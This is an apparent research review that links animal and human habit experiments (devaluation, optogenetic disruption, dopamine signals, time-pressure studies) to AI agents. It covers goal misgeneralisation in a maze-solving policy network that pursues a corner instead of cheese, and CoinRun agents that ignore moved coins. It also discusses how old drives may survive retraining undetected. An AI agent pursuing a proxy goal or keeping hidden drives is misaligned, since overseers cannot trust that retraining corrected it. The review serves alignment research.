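In *Reversible online control of habitual behavior by optogenetic perturbation of medial prefrontal cortex*, Smith, Virkud and colleagues (2012) studied what happens to a habit after another one replaces it by optogenetically perturbing the infralimbic cortex. According to the US National Institute of Mental Health's summary, *Switching Off a Specific Brain Region Can Alter Ingrained Habits in Rats*, rats ran down a T-shaped maze, where a cue signalled whether to turn towards chocolate milk or sugar water. After the rats had trained for a long time, the researchers paired the milk with a drug that causes nausea. The rats then refused to drink the milk but kept running to that side when cued.

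The researchers had made cells in the infralimbic cortex sensitive to light so that a laser could disrupt them for about three seconds during each run. With the laser on, the rats cut their runs to the milk side by about half. The change took three trials on average and sometimes happened during the first. The rats kept avoiding the milk side on later days without the laser. The disruption had no measurable effect on their general ability to run the maze or their motivation to drink.

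Over the following weeks the rats developed a new habit of running to the sugar-water side even when the cue pointed to the milk, although these wrong turns earned them nothing. Their runs grew faster, and they stopped looking both ways at the junction, as they had when the first habit formed. When the researchers disrupted the infralimbic cortex again, the rats dropped the new habit within two trials on average and returned to the old one, turning towards the milk when cued.

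A general recovery of taste for the milk does not explain why the laser changed the rats' route, because they still avoided the milk in their home cages, even during infralimbic disruption. They did drink it when they reached it in the maze, however, which makes it less certain that the restored run was a pure habit. Smith and Graybiel suggest that the infralimbic cortex promotes the newest habit without storing the older ones, so when it stops working, the animal falls back on what it did before, which was planning in the first case and the original habit in the second.

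The rats' original habit persisted even though they had not shown it for weeks. If a trained agent stored responses in the same way, a developer who retrained it to remove a drive could not conclude that the drive was gone just because the old response had stopped appearing.

Smith and Graybiel also disrupted the infralimbic cortex every day throughout the long phase of training. These rats did not form the habit, and they avoided the devalued side as rats with little practice do. This suggests that the region helps build habits as well as select among them.

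### Where a habit begins and ends

Smith and Graybiel recorded neurons in the infralimbic cortex and the dorsolateral striatum while rats learned the maze. In the striatum, many cells came to fire mainly at the beginning and end of a run and fired less in between. The reviewers take this as a sign that practice combines the separate movements into one unit, which matches Balleine and Dezfouli's proposal that practice joins single actions into sequences.

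The way the habit broke down supports the idea. When the researchers devalued both drinks, the actions nearest the reward changed first. The rats stopped drinking, then stopped turning as the cue directed, but kept starting runs. In a much older experiment, Carr and Watson moved the food and end wall of a maze closer, and well-trained rats ran straight past the food and into the wall.

The recordings fit less well with the idea that the dorsolateral striatum stores a link from each cue to a response. Smith and Graybiel found few cells there that preferred a particular pairing of cue and response. The pattern of activity at the start and end of runs also appeared early, while the rats still avoided a devalued drink. It was strongest on runs where the rat did not pause to look both ways, whether or not the run had become a habit. A similar pattern appeared in the infralimbic cortex only later,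 around when the rats stopped responding to devaluation.

These are correlations, but Crego and colleagues later tested the striatum's role directly. Neuroscience News' *How the brain forms habits* reports that briefly exciting the dorsolateral striatum as rats set off made their runs shorter and less hesitant. Different circuits may still control whether an action is a habit and how often an animal performs it, according to Brain/MINDS's *How Two Brain Circuits Drive Habit Formation and Strength* (2026). An agent that performs an action fast and often may therefore not be acting out of habit.

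### Habits without values

Silencing a brain region can show that a habit depends on it, but not what the region stores. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* sets out the account that it stores a cached value. Miller and colleagues favour the account that it stores only a record of what the animal has tended to do in that situation. Neither the value nor the record changes while a rat is away from the lever, so both accounts predict that an overtrained rat will keep pressing after the food is devalued.

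*Habits without Values*, by Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, turns the second account into a model. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* uses the same learning equation, and *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* writes a version of it for each available action. If the agent takes action a in situation s, and b is any action it could have taken instead, then:

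H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α[1 − H(s,a)]

H(s,b) ← H(s,b) + α[0 − H(s,b)]

H is the strength of the habit and α is the learning rate. Each time the agent acts, the strength of the chosen action moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1, and the strengths of the other actions move the same fraction of the way towards 0. Unlike the rule for cached values, this rule has no reward r inside the bracket, so the habit grows in the same way however much food the action earns, even if it earns none.

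In the two-lever example, let α be 0.1 again and let both habits start at 0. The rat presses the left lever 50 times for pellets worth 10, and then the pellets become worthless.

| | Cached value of left lever | Habit strength of left lever |
|---|---|---|
| After 50 presses for wanted pellets | 9.95 | 0.995 |
| After 3 more left presses, for worthless pellets | 7.25 | 0.996 |
| After 3 right presses instead | 9.95 | 0.725 |

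Pressing for worthless food lowers the cached value but slightly strengthens the habit. The habit weakens only when the rat does something else in the same situation. In this example, the habit of pressing the right lever becomes stronger than the habit of pressing the left after seven right presses in a row, and a process other than habit has to produce those presses.

In the model, that process is goal-directed control, which also explains how useful habits form. The habit system counts every action, including those the goal-directed system chose. If an animal keeps choosing the same action for good reasons, the habit system learns to produce it regardless of those reasons. Miller and colleagues simulated an agent that could take action A, which was rewarded half the time, or action B, which was never rewarded. After 1,000 trials they swapped the rewards. The goal-directed system soon learned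 that B was better, but the habit system kept favouring A long after the swap, until the agent had been choosing B consistently.

The agent chose its actions using a weighted combination of the two systems. The goal-directed system's weight fell as the habit grew, and rose again when the agent began to earn less than that system calculated it could. Without something like this later increase, a strong enough habit could keep strengthening itself indefinitely.

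Unlike the devaluation experiments, experiments that vary repetition and reward independently can separate the two accounts. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) did this with people in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*. They found that choosing a response more often strengthened the habit, and that the habit had little relation to measures based on value. In mice, researchers have looked for the teaching signal that a system that learns habits through repetition would need.

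### A dopamine signal for repeated actions

Some of the neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, signal reward prediction errors, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the one it expected. The square bracket in the rule for cached values is a reward prediction error, while the one in the habit rule is a prediction error about the animal's own behaviour. If the animal takes an action whose habit strength is 0.2, the error in the habit rule is 0.8. Once the strength is 0.995, the error is 0.005. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found dopamine activity that behaves like the error in the habit rule.

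In their task, a mouse poked its nose into a central port and heard a burst of overlapping tones. Water was available at a port on one side if most of the tones were low, and at a port on the other side if most were high. When the researchers inactivated the tail of the striatum, the region at its rear end, in expert mice, the mice chose less accurately. Inactivating the dorsomedial striatum had no such effect. Mice that lost the tail of the striatum before training, or only the dopamine neurons that supply it, learned more slowly and never became as accurate as the others.

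The researchers then measured dopamine with a fluorescent sensor. In the ventral striatum, a lower region associated with reward, dopamine rose when the mice received water and dipped when they did not. In the tail of the striatum, it rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. This response did not change when the researchers left out the sound on some trials, or when the reward was larger or smaller than the mouse expected.

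A signal that simply accompanied movement would stay the same for the same movement. Greenstreet and colleagues checked whether this one depended on how predictable the movement was:

- It shrank as the mice learned the task, and changes in their speed and turning did not account for the decline.
- It was smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard the same sound.
- It grew when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, so that the mouse made a practised movement after an unfamiliar cue. White noise on its own, while mice wandered around an open arena, had no significant effect.

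To test whether the signal drives learning, the researchers triggered extra dopamine in the tail on one side of the brain as mice left the central port, on trials where the sound favoured the opposite side. Over the session, the mice became biased towards that opposite side. They were no more likely to choose it on the stimulated trials themselves, so the dopamine changed what they learned rather than directly causing the movement. The same stimulation had no effect when given at the moment of reward. The mice also did not come to prefer places where they received it, which suggests it was not pleasant in itself.

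Naturally occurring dopamine showed the same relationship. After a large response in the tail of the striatum, a mouse was more likely to repeat its choice, and its next path was more like the last one.

A system that learns only from this signal cannot learn the task. At first a mouse goes left and right about equally often after each sound, so a system that strengthens whatever the mouse does will strengthen both, and the mouse will keep choosing at random. In the researchers' computer model, a reward system had to learn to favour the correct side first. The repetition system then reinforced that preference, and the two together learned faster than the reward system alone. When the researchers also let the reward system's influence on actions fade once rewards became predictable, the repetition system took control without a separate mechanism for the handover.

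The mice followed a similar course. Inactivating cells in the tail did little early in training. The effect began to grow consistently once the mice were choosing correctly more than 65% of the time, by which point they already had a preference to repeat.

The evidence that mice learn to repeat actions from this signal is strong, because the researchers both measured and manipulated it. The evidence linking the signal to devaluation is less direct. It consists of models in which associations formed this way do not change when the outcome loses its value, and the finding that monkeys keep responses stored in the tail for more than 100 days without reward. Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the tail also responds to threats such as puffs of air. Greenstreet and colleagues saw such responses in the same mice, and suggest that separate groups of neurons may carry the two signals.

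### From rodent brains to trained networks

The rodent experiments show that the same animal can know what an action leads to, no longer want that outcome, and still perform the action because of a cue. They also show that this response can persist underneath newer behaviour. Both could therefore happen in an artificial agent. How likely they are depends on how closely the agent's training resembles an animal's, and the two differ in some respects.

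A brain has several teaching signals, which reach different regions. The typical policy network has one reward, and its training algorithm uses that reward to adjust every weight. For a network that converts scores into probabilities, a standard rule changes the score of the action it has just taken in proportion to

A × (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the network gave the action and A is how much better the result was than expected. The second factor has the same form as an action prediction error. But here the reward term multiplies it, so if the result is exactly as good as expected, A is 0 and repetition strengthens nothing. A network that learns by copying demonstrations is closer to the habit model, because its rule keeps the factor 1 − p and has no reward term.

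A policy network can still acquire contextual drives from reward alone. If moving towards a certain object nearly always led to success in training, the algorithm would have strengthened that response whether or not the network also learned to plan. But the network lacks the mouse's second route to a habit, in which an action becomes habitual just because the animal keeps repeating it.

Rodents and trained networks also differ in anatomy. Manusky and colleagues could silence the dorsolateral striatum and leave the mice able to act on what they wanted, because habitual and goal-directed control depend on brain regions that can be silenced separately. Ordinary training doesn't require a network to keep its drives and its planning apart. The same activations may serve both, in which case deleting a drive would damage the search that researchers hoped to retarget. Researchers can test this by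 following the rodent design, disabling the activations that seem to carry the drive, changing the goal, and checking whether the agent pursues the new goal competently.

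## People given a new rule after long practice

An experimenter can explain a new rule to a person, check that the person has understood it and then test whether an old response comes back. This makes such experiments the closest human match to giving an AI agent an imposed target. The participants know and accept the new goal, so neither ignorance nor reluctance explains a return to the old response. People who have practised for days often return to it when they must respond within about half a second, but they mostly follow the new rule when they have more time. Researchers disagree about whether laboratory training gives people habits that appear even without time pressure.

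### Old responses that return under time pressure

Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, taught 22 people to press one of four keys for each of four unfamiliar symbols. Everyone completed two versions of the experiment with different symbols. In one version they practised for 4,000 trials over four days. In the other they practised only until they had responded correctly to each symbol five times in a row. The researchers then swapped the keys for two of the four symbols.

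Participants learned the new rule at their own pace. They needed 44 trials on average after four days of practice and 40 after minimal practice, so the long practice seemed to make no difference. There was no sign of a habit in the trial counts alone.

The next test controlled how long participants had to prepare. They heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. The symbol appeared at a random moment up to 1.2 seconds before that tone. When it appeared less than about 300 milliseconds before the tone, participants could only guess. With 300 to 600 milliseconds, those who had practised for four days pressed the old key for the swapped symbols more often than chance. With more time, they mostly pressed the new key. After minimal practice, participants never pressed the old key more often than chance.

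In the first 300 milliseconds after accurate responses became possible, old responses were 25 percentage points more common after four days of practice than after minimal practice. In the next 300 milliseconds, the difference fell to 7 points. General familiarity with the task does not explain the difference, because half of the participants did the minimal-practice version after the four-day version, and they showed no habit for the new symbols.

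Hardwick and colleagues propose that a familiar symbol makes a person prepare the old response without necessarily starting it. A slower, goal-directed process then prepares the correct response, which replaces the old one if the hand has not yet moved. In their model, the old response is ready at time A and the new one at time B, and both times vary from trial to trial. If the person has to respond at time t, then, leaving out guesses:

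P(old response) = P(A < t) × P(B > t)

Suppose, for illustration, that the new response takes 550 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 100, and the old response takes 400, with a standard deviation of 50. At 450 milliseconds, the old response is ready on 84% of trials and the new one is not yet ready on 84%, so the person gives the old response 71% of the time. The last column shows what happens if more practice makes the old response 50 milliseconds faster and changes nothing else.

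| Time allowed | Old response, ready at 400 ms on average | Old response, ready at 350 ms on average |
|---|---|---|
| 300 ms | 2% | 16% |
| 450 ms | 71% | 82% |
| 600 ms | 31% | 31% |
| 800 ms | 1% | 1% |

A second experiment showed much the same pattern in fourteen other people, who practised for 20 days, or 20,000 trials, before the swap. Under time pressure they gave the old response more often than the four-day group had. The researchers' model of the four-day group predicted an increase of about the right size when they changed only the speed of the old response. The correct new response was not slower by a statistically significant amount. Extra practice may therefore make a habit appear sooner without making it harder to override.

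The 20-day group also made more errors while learning the new rule at their own pace, and needed 76 trials to master it. They made most of these errors when they responded quickly, and Hardwick and colleagues suspect that they were still working at the pace they had practiced. If so, long practice can lead people to act before their slower process has finished, even when they have time to wait.

In these experiments, people have the right plan but can still make the practiced response, depending on when they have to act. They can often avoid this error by waiting, but a network that performs the same number of computing steps before every move can't do so unless its designers let it compute for longer.

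The experiment differs from retargeting in that the participants wanted to press the correct key throughout, while the researchers changed which key was correct. Devaluation is closer to a change of goal.

### The dispute over habits in people

Long training can make rats and mice keep working for food they no longer want. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported the same effect in people. Their participants pressed keys at their own pace to earn two kinds of snack, then ate one of the snacks until it lost its appeal. Afterwards, the 16 people who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while the 15 who had trained for three days kept pressing for it.

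De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five failed attempts to produce habits through extra training. Two of them used Tricomi's task. Given the size of the original effect, eight people per group should have been enough to detect it again, and de Wit and colleagues aimed for at least 24. In another experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some had two training trials with each signal and others had 33. The researchers then disconnected the electrode on one wrist and counted how often students still pressed the pedal that had protected it. Students with more training did not press it more often than those with less.

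Two further replications of Tricomi's study, by Pool and colleagues and by Gera and colleagues, also found no effect of extra training. In both, most participants kept pressing for the unwanted snack however long they had trained. Both teams concluded that one day of training on the task is enough to produce a habit, which would leave no room for extra training to show an effect.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think many of these people still wanted the food. Participants knew nobody would make them eat what they earned during the test, and they could save it for later. The researchers reanalysed both datasets and found that people whose liking for the devalued snack had fallen less also changed their behaviour less (correlations of 0.20 and 0.28). A fall in hunger did not predict a change in behaviour in either dataset.

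Their own experiment with money also compared 55 students who trained for one day with 52 who trained for three. One key earned gold and another earned diamonds, until the students received a message that gold would now cost them money. Of these students, 71 clearly cut back on gold, including 56% of those with one day of training and 77% of those with three. Most of the others cut back a little. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that one day of training already produces habits in most people and that further training cannot weaken them.

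There is a strong case that failed devaluation produced some of the apparent habits, but this does not explain all of the variation in behaviour. Even in the new experiment, how well the devaluation had worked correlated only 0.32 with how much behaviour changed. The threat of losing money also gives people a reason to restrain a habit, so the new task might hide real habits as well as remove false ones. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues expect human habits to show mainly when something, such as a deadline, hinders deliberate control.

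Experiments that changed what a response achieves, instead of what its outcome is worth, gave the same negative result. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) describes three of them. In one, 50 students could press a key once a second while a shape was on the screen. Each student trained for 24 two-minute blocks with one shape and six with another. During training, a press had a 60% chance of earning a reward and waiting earned nothing. During the test, waiting had a 90% chance of earning a reward, so pressing was now a mistake.

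Students went from pressing in 90% of the available seconds to 38% with the first shape, and from 88% to 36% with the second. Overtrained mice facing a similar reversal had kept pressing and lost rewards. Unlike the mice, the students had been told that rewards could arrive without a press. Three days on a simple task is also very little practice compared with most everyday habits, so these failures to produce habits are better evidence about laboratory training than about how people behave at home.

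### Doing something else or doing nothing

If deadlines expose hidden habits, they should expose them after devaluation as well as after a rule change. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does time pressure reveal habits?* by giving two groups the same training and different tests. Participants helped a character called Sam contact four organisations, each by phone or by bicycle. A correct choice earned points and a picture, of faces for some organisations and landscapes for others. Everyone completed 1,440 training trials over six days.

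One group of 28 people then learned that two of the organisations had swapped their preferred method of contact. The other 29 people learned that Sam was bored with either faces or landscapes, and that they should stop responding to the organisations that led to that outcome. In both tests, participants had to respond when a tone sounded and had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare.

The researchers calculated a habit index for each test:

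Devaluation index = 1 − (share of responses for the wanted outcome − share of responses for the unwanted outcome)

Remapping index = 1 − (share of correct responses under unchanged rules − share of old responses under changed rules)

A person who follows the new instructions perfectly scores 0 on either index. The table gives the averages from the researchers' statistical models.

| Time to prepare | After the change of rule | After devaluation |
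|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.5 seconds | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.5–0.8 seconds | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 0.8–1.1 seconds | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| 1.1–1.4 seconds | 0.10 | 0.32 |

Extra time greatly reduced old responses after the rule changed but made little difference after devaluation. The raw number of responses for the unwanted outcome rose slightly with more time, although much of that rise came from two people who did the opposite of their instructions.

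One reason for the contrast is that people in a hurry tend not to respond at all. When participants in the devaluation test had the least time, they failed to respond on about a fifth of the trials where they should have responded. On trials with the unwanted outcome, not responding was correct, so failing to respond in time looked like self-control. After a rule change, people had to press something, and the old response was the one they had practised.

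Another likely reason is that participants did not know the outcomes well. Before training, they scored 93% on a test of which organisation led to which picture, but after training they scored 79%. The researchers corrected their mistakes before the devaluation test, yet those who had scored worse still tended to respond more for the unwanted outcome. Some of them may have been pursuing points as before, without a clear idea of which picture would follow.

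The remapping result also has a weakness, because there were only two possible responses and a person who guessed before recalling the new rule would give the old response half the time. A group with minimal training would have shown how much guessing contributed, but Rafei and colleagues did not include one. Hardwick's experiment had such a comparison and used four keys, so it is the better evidence that the old response itself returns.

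Rafei and colleagues also cite work in which people's scores on the two kinds of test were each reliable but did not correlate with each other. A person who passes one test may therefore fail the other. The same could apply to an AI agent given a new goal. A test the agent can pass by doing nothing could miss a drive that appears when it has to do something new.

### Practised sequences that help or hinder a goal

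People may be able to use a habit when it helps with a new goal and resist it when it does not. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (Wagner, Frölich and colleagues, 2026) tested both situations in one task. On most trials, a target appeared in one of four positions, and participants had 600 milliseconds to press the matching key. The 60 participants each completed 14 blocks of 480 trials over two days. In alternate blocks, the targets repeated the same 12-step sequence, which the researchers did not tell participants about.

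On 15% of trials, two targets appeared and the participant chose between them. One earned a point 80% of the time and the other 20%, and participants knew which positions were more likely to earn one. In the blocks with the sequence, one of the two targets was always the next step in it. That target was the better one half the time, so habit and goal favored the same target on half of these trials and different targets on the rest.

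Participants chose the better target on about 85% of these trials. Compared with the random blocks, they did so more often when the sequence agreed with the goal and less often when it clashed. They were about 17 milliseconds faster when the two agreed than when they clashed. People who had gained more speed from the sequence on ordinary trials tended to show a larger difference in their choices between agreeing and clashing trials, with a correlation of 0.65. The learning that made routine responses faster also seems to have biased the choices.

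The researchers modelled each choice by adding a contribution from the goal to one from the habit:

P(better target) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G + H))

G depends on the difference between the rewards the person has learned to expect from the two targets. H depends on how often the person has made each of the two responses after the same two preceding key presses, whether or not those responses were rewarded. If someone has pressed one key on 90 of the 100 occasions after a particular pair of presses, that key gets a repetition score of 0.9.

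With a G of 2 and no habit, the person chooses the better target 88% of the time, the same rate as the agent at the junction with no cue. A helpful habit with an H of 1 raises this to 95%, and a clashing habit with an H of −1 lowers it to 73%. If the person can halve the influence of the clashing habit, the rate rises to 82%.

Models with the repetition score predicted choices better than models that used only learned rewards. This fits the view of Miller and colleagues that repetition alone builds habits. However, the reward-only models stored a value for each position rather than for each sequence of presses, so the comparison does not rule out a habit based on the rewards that sequences had earned.

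Substantial evidence showed that the habit's influence changed when it clashed with the goal for 30 of the 60 participants. The evidence favoured a constant influence for seven and was unclear for the other 23. Models that let the habit's influence vary had only a small advantage across the whole group. Still, the result suggests that some people can weaken a habit within a fraction of a second, so adding a fixed push from the habit to a fixed push from the goal would overstate how often they fail.

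A further model of choices and response times suggests how they do this. In this model, evidence builds up from a starting point until it reaches the threshold for one of the two targets. When the sequence agreed with the goal, the starting point was closer to the better target. When the sequence conflicted with the goal, the starting point hardly moved, but evidence for the better target built up more slowly. Participants apparently used helpful habits before the choice appeared and had to deal with unhelpful ones afterwards, when the deadline was close.

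### Old values decide which options come to mind

Waiting gives people time to plan, but they can only choose among the options they think of. Morris, Phillips and colleagues, in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, argue that people use cached values to come up with a few options, then choose among them by planning. They support this with nine experiments on 3,972 people.

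In one experiment, participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner, and then listed every dish that had come to mind. Of these dishes, 66% scored above the midpoint of a scale for how much participants usually liked them, but only 49% scored above the midpoint for how well they suited the situation. Of the dishes participants chose, 85% scored above the midpoint for suitability. General liking did not significantly affect the final choice.

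People listed the dishes from memory and rated them afterwards, and a dish they like may also be easier to recall. Other experiments avoided the second problem by creating the values in the laboratory. Participants first learned a point value from 1 to 12 for each month. They then had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, and the researchers stressed that the old points no longer mattered. Months that had been worth more still came to mind more often. Once a month had come to mind, its old points had no significant effect on whether the person chose it.

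This effect was small. In the three experiments with this design, which included about 1,000 people in total, the odds of thinking of a 12-point month were roughly 26% to 42% higher than for a 1-point month. People could also search partly by what the new problem required, as when they thought of soft foods for a sore mouth. Both the new goal and the old values therefore influence which options people consider.

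Repetition mattered less here than in Wagner's task. How often people ate a dish predicted whether it came to mind, but how much they liked it was a stronger predictor. Only one of the experiments with months varied how often people had chosen each month independently of its points, and frequency had no detectable effect. So the habits that bring options to mind may form through reward, even if motor habits form mainly through repetition.

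A simulation by Morris and colleagues shows why a mind might work this way. An agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Evaluating an action for the present situation takes 1 unit, performing one takes 25, and looking up a cached value takes none. An agent that evaluates every action finds the best one but can perform it only once. An agent that relies on cached values alone can act 41 times but often chooses badly. An agent that evaluates only the five actions with the highest cached values can act 34 times and usually chooses better than the second agent. Unless the cached values matched the present situation perfectly, the agents did best when they considered 2 to 12 options.

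The arrangement works well as long as old values are a fair guide to the new situation, but an imposed target can make them a poor one. In another experiment, the researchers asked some people which meal they would most want someone to cook for them and others which meal they would least want. The second group were more than six times as likely to think of a dish they liked as the first group were to think of one they disliked. People in the second group understood the question and could reject the wrong answers, but their favourites still came to mind.

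Habits can also influence whether people plan. Kool et al. give the example of someone who habitually checks the traffic reports before leaving work, and then uses them to plan a route. They add that habits can even drive which goals people select.

If a trained agent's planner also used cached values to select the options it considers, retargeting could fail in the way Shah feared, because the planner would choose well from a poor list. To find the problem, a researcher would have to examine the list as well as the planner's final comparisons, which would look correct.

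## A maze agent drawn to both cheese and a corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, by Ulisse Mini, Alex Turner and colleagues, describes experiments on a network that steers a cartoon mouse through mazes. The mouse is drawn to cheese, and also to the top-right corner, because the cheese was always near that corner during training. By overwriting a single activation while the network was running, the researchers could send the mouse to other parts of a maze, though this worked least well for places far from its usual route to the corner.

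### Goal misgeneralisation

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained this network and 14 others for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, each on 100,000 computer-generated mazes. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner, and reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the game. The networks differed only in where the cheese could be during training. It was always in the top-right square for the first network, somewhere in the top-right 2×2 block for the second, and so on up to 15×15. Mini and Turner's team mostly studied the network trained with a 5×5 block.

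That network has 3.5 million parameters, or adjustable weights, and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Its input is a 64×64-pixel image of the whole maze, and its output is a probability for each of the four directions and for staying put. It has no memory, so each move depends only on the current image. The mazes measure up to 25×25 squares and contain no loops, so there is exactly one shortest route between any two squares.

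After training, the researchers put the cheese anywhere in the maze. The mouse sometimes walked to it and sometimes ignored it and headed for the top right. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new environment keeps the skills it learned but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. If the mouse had bumped into walls instead, that would have been a capability failure. The reward was correct, since the designers wanted the mouse to reach the cheese and rewarded only that.

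Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for this kind of failure. Training must be varied enough to give the agent skills that work in new places, and something else must accompany the reward in training and come apart from it later. They also propose a formal test, which compares two probabilities for the path τ that an agent takes:

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

The left side is the probability of that path for an agent pursuing some goal, averaged over many possible goals. The right side is its probability under rules of behaviour that serve no particular goal. If the left side is larger and the agent earns little reward, the agent has misgeneralised its goal. In a small grid world, the researchers moved the goal and tested a path that led to its old position. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that the path was goal-directed. It gave 0.07 for the path of an agent that got stuck because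 its starting point had moved.

"Goal-directed" has a weaker meaning here than in the psychology of learning. The test measures only behaviour, so an agent could pass it either by planning a route or by using a learned response that reliably leads somewhere. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not show an agent that has learned an internal optimisation process, such as search.

### Why the corner kept its pull

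The network trained with cheese in a single square ignored the cheese when it was anywhere else, which is unsurprising because it could earn every reward in training without responding to the cheese. Langosco and colleagues found the same in CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level could find them anywhere.

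The maze agents relied on location more persistently, continuing until the area that could contain cheese was quite large. For the 5×5 network, the corner was an imperfect substitute for the cheese, since a mouse that walked to the corner and stopped there would often have missed it. But a mouse could have collected every reward by heading for the top right until the cheese was near, and then turning towards it. Almost the whole journey was the same for both targets, so little in training would have removed the attraction to the corner.

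Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this point in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. If the reward in each maze lies between 0 and 1, and following the wrong goal lowers it in only a fraction α of the training mazes, an agent that always follows the wrong goal loses at most α on average. Training that stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible average can therefore leave the wrong goal in place when α is no larger than ε. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes, the agent loses at most 0.01 on average.

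Their remedy is to choose training mazes by regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a maze and the reward the agent gets. For a mouse that ignores cheese, regret is high when the cheese is far from the corner, so training concentrates on those mazes. In experiments, this made agents more likely to learn the right goal but did not always succeed. It also has to happen during training, so someone who retargets a finished agent still has to deal with any drives it already has.

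The attraction to the corner could also be left over from early training. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a later study of the same 5×5 network, speculates that the mouse first learned to go to the corner and later learned to go to the cheese. Training may then have ended when the mouse succeeded every time, before the old goal had disappeared.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether early goals persist in other maze agents. They trained 12 agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, then trained copies of each to reach a different object, which gave 96 agents trained in two stages. When offered pairs of objects, these agents were still drawn to features of the first target, even those the second target lacked. Their old preferences showed without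 any intervention, whereas Smith and colleagues had to disrupt a rat's brain to bring back its original habit.

It is hard to predict which feature an agent will keep pursuing. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to reach a yellow line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young's agents usually favoured shape.

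### The choice between cheese and corner

In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the corner start out together and then split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They ran the mouse through 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and cheese outside the top-right 5×5 block. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes.

They then used logistic regression to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. This method turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. Three distances were enough to predict the outcome correctly in 82.4% of new mazes. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of the three was longer. The table shows how accuracy fell when the researchers left out one of the distances.

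| Distances used for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without the straight line from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without the number of steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight line from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |
| None (always predict that the mouse reaches the cheese) | 71.4% |

The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most, possibly because cheese near the corner looks more like the cheese that earned rewards in training and so draws the mouse more strongly.

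The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese helped to predict the mouse's behaviour even after the regression had taken the number of steps into account. The mouse cannot walk through walls, so a planner that discounts reward for each step would value cheese 20 steps away the same whether it was just behind a wall or on the far side of the maze. Mini and colleagues infer that being visually close to cheese activates the pursuit of it. If so, the network has a contextual drive, and nearby cheese is the cue.

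The evidence for this effect is fairly weak. The number of steps and the straight-line distance are strongly correlated (0.89), so their effects are hard to separate. The direction of the effect was stable across 2,000 random divisions of the data, but leaving out the straight-line distance lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and did not lower it at all in a second batch of 10,000 runs. Among 13 of the networks, including the 5×5 one, a longer straight-line distance made cheese less likely in nine, had no effect in three and made cheese more likely in one.

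The effect of walking distance is better established. When the researchers edited a maze to lengthen the walk to the cheese without changing either straight-line distance, the mouse became much less likely to turn towards the cheese. A drive that responded only to visual closeness would not have changed, so the network must also use some information about the route.

Even if straight-line distance affects the mouse, the network could still be planning. The A* search that Wentworth and Shah discussed can use the straight-line distance to the goal to estimate the distance remaining. A planner that could not trace every route to the end might rely on a similar estimate and undervalue cheese that is far away in a straight line. A planner could also have an unusual goal, such as one that gives a little value to every move spent near the corner and more to reaching the cheese.

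Longer routes may reduce success partly because they give the mouse more chances to make a mistake, even if it is equally drawn to the cheese at any distance. The regression predicted whether the mouse reached the cheese, and the mouse picks each move at random according to the network's probabilities. If it made the right move 98% of the time and any mistake sent it off course for good, it would complete a 10-step route 82% of the time and a 30-step route only 55% of the time.

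Brown and Young's agents seem at first to have much steadier preferences. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent and predicted choices with the formula

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

An object with a score of 2 should therefore beat one with a score of 1 in 73% of choices. The researchers left some pairs out when fitting the scores, and the scores correctly predicted the more frequently chosen object in about 90% of those pairs. But each pair's result was an average over 100 mazes, in which either object might have been closer. An agent strongly influenced by distance could still have produced averages like these.

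### Channels that track the cheese

The 11 channels that track the cheese are in a layer about halfway through the network. This layer has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid, which makes 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues found the 11 by moving the cheese around and looking for channels whose pattern moved with it. In channel 55, for example, the activations are positive around the cheese and mostly negative elsewhere.

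The researchers replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze and measured how often the most probable move at the decision square changed. Over 200 mazes, the move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

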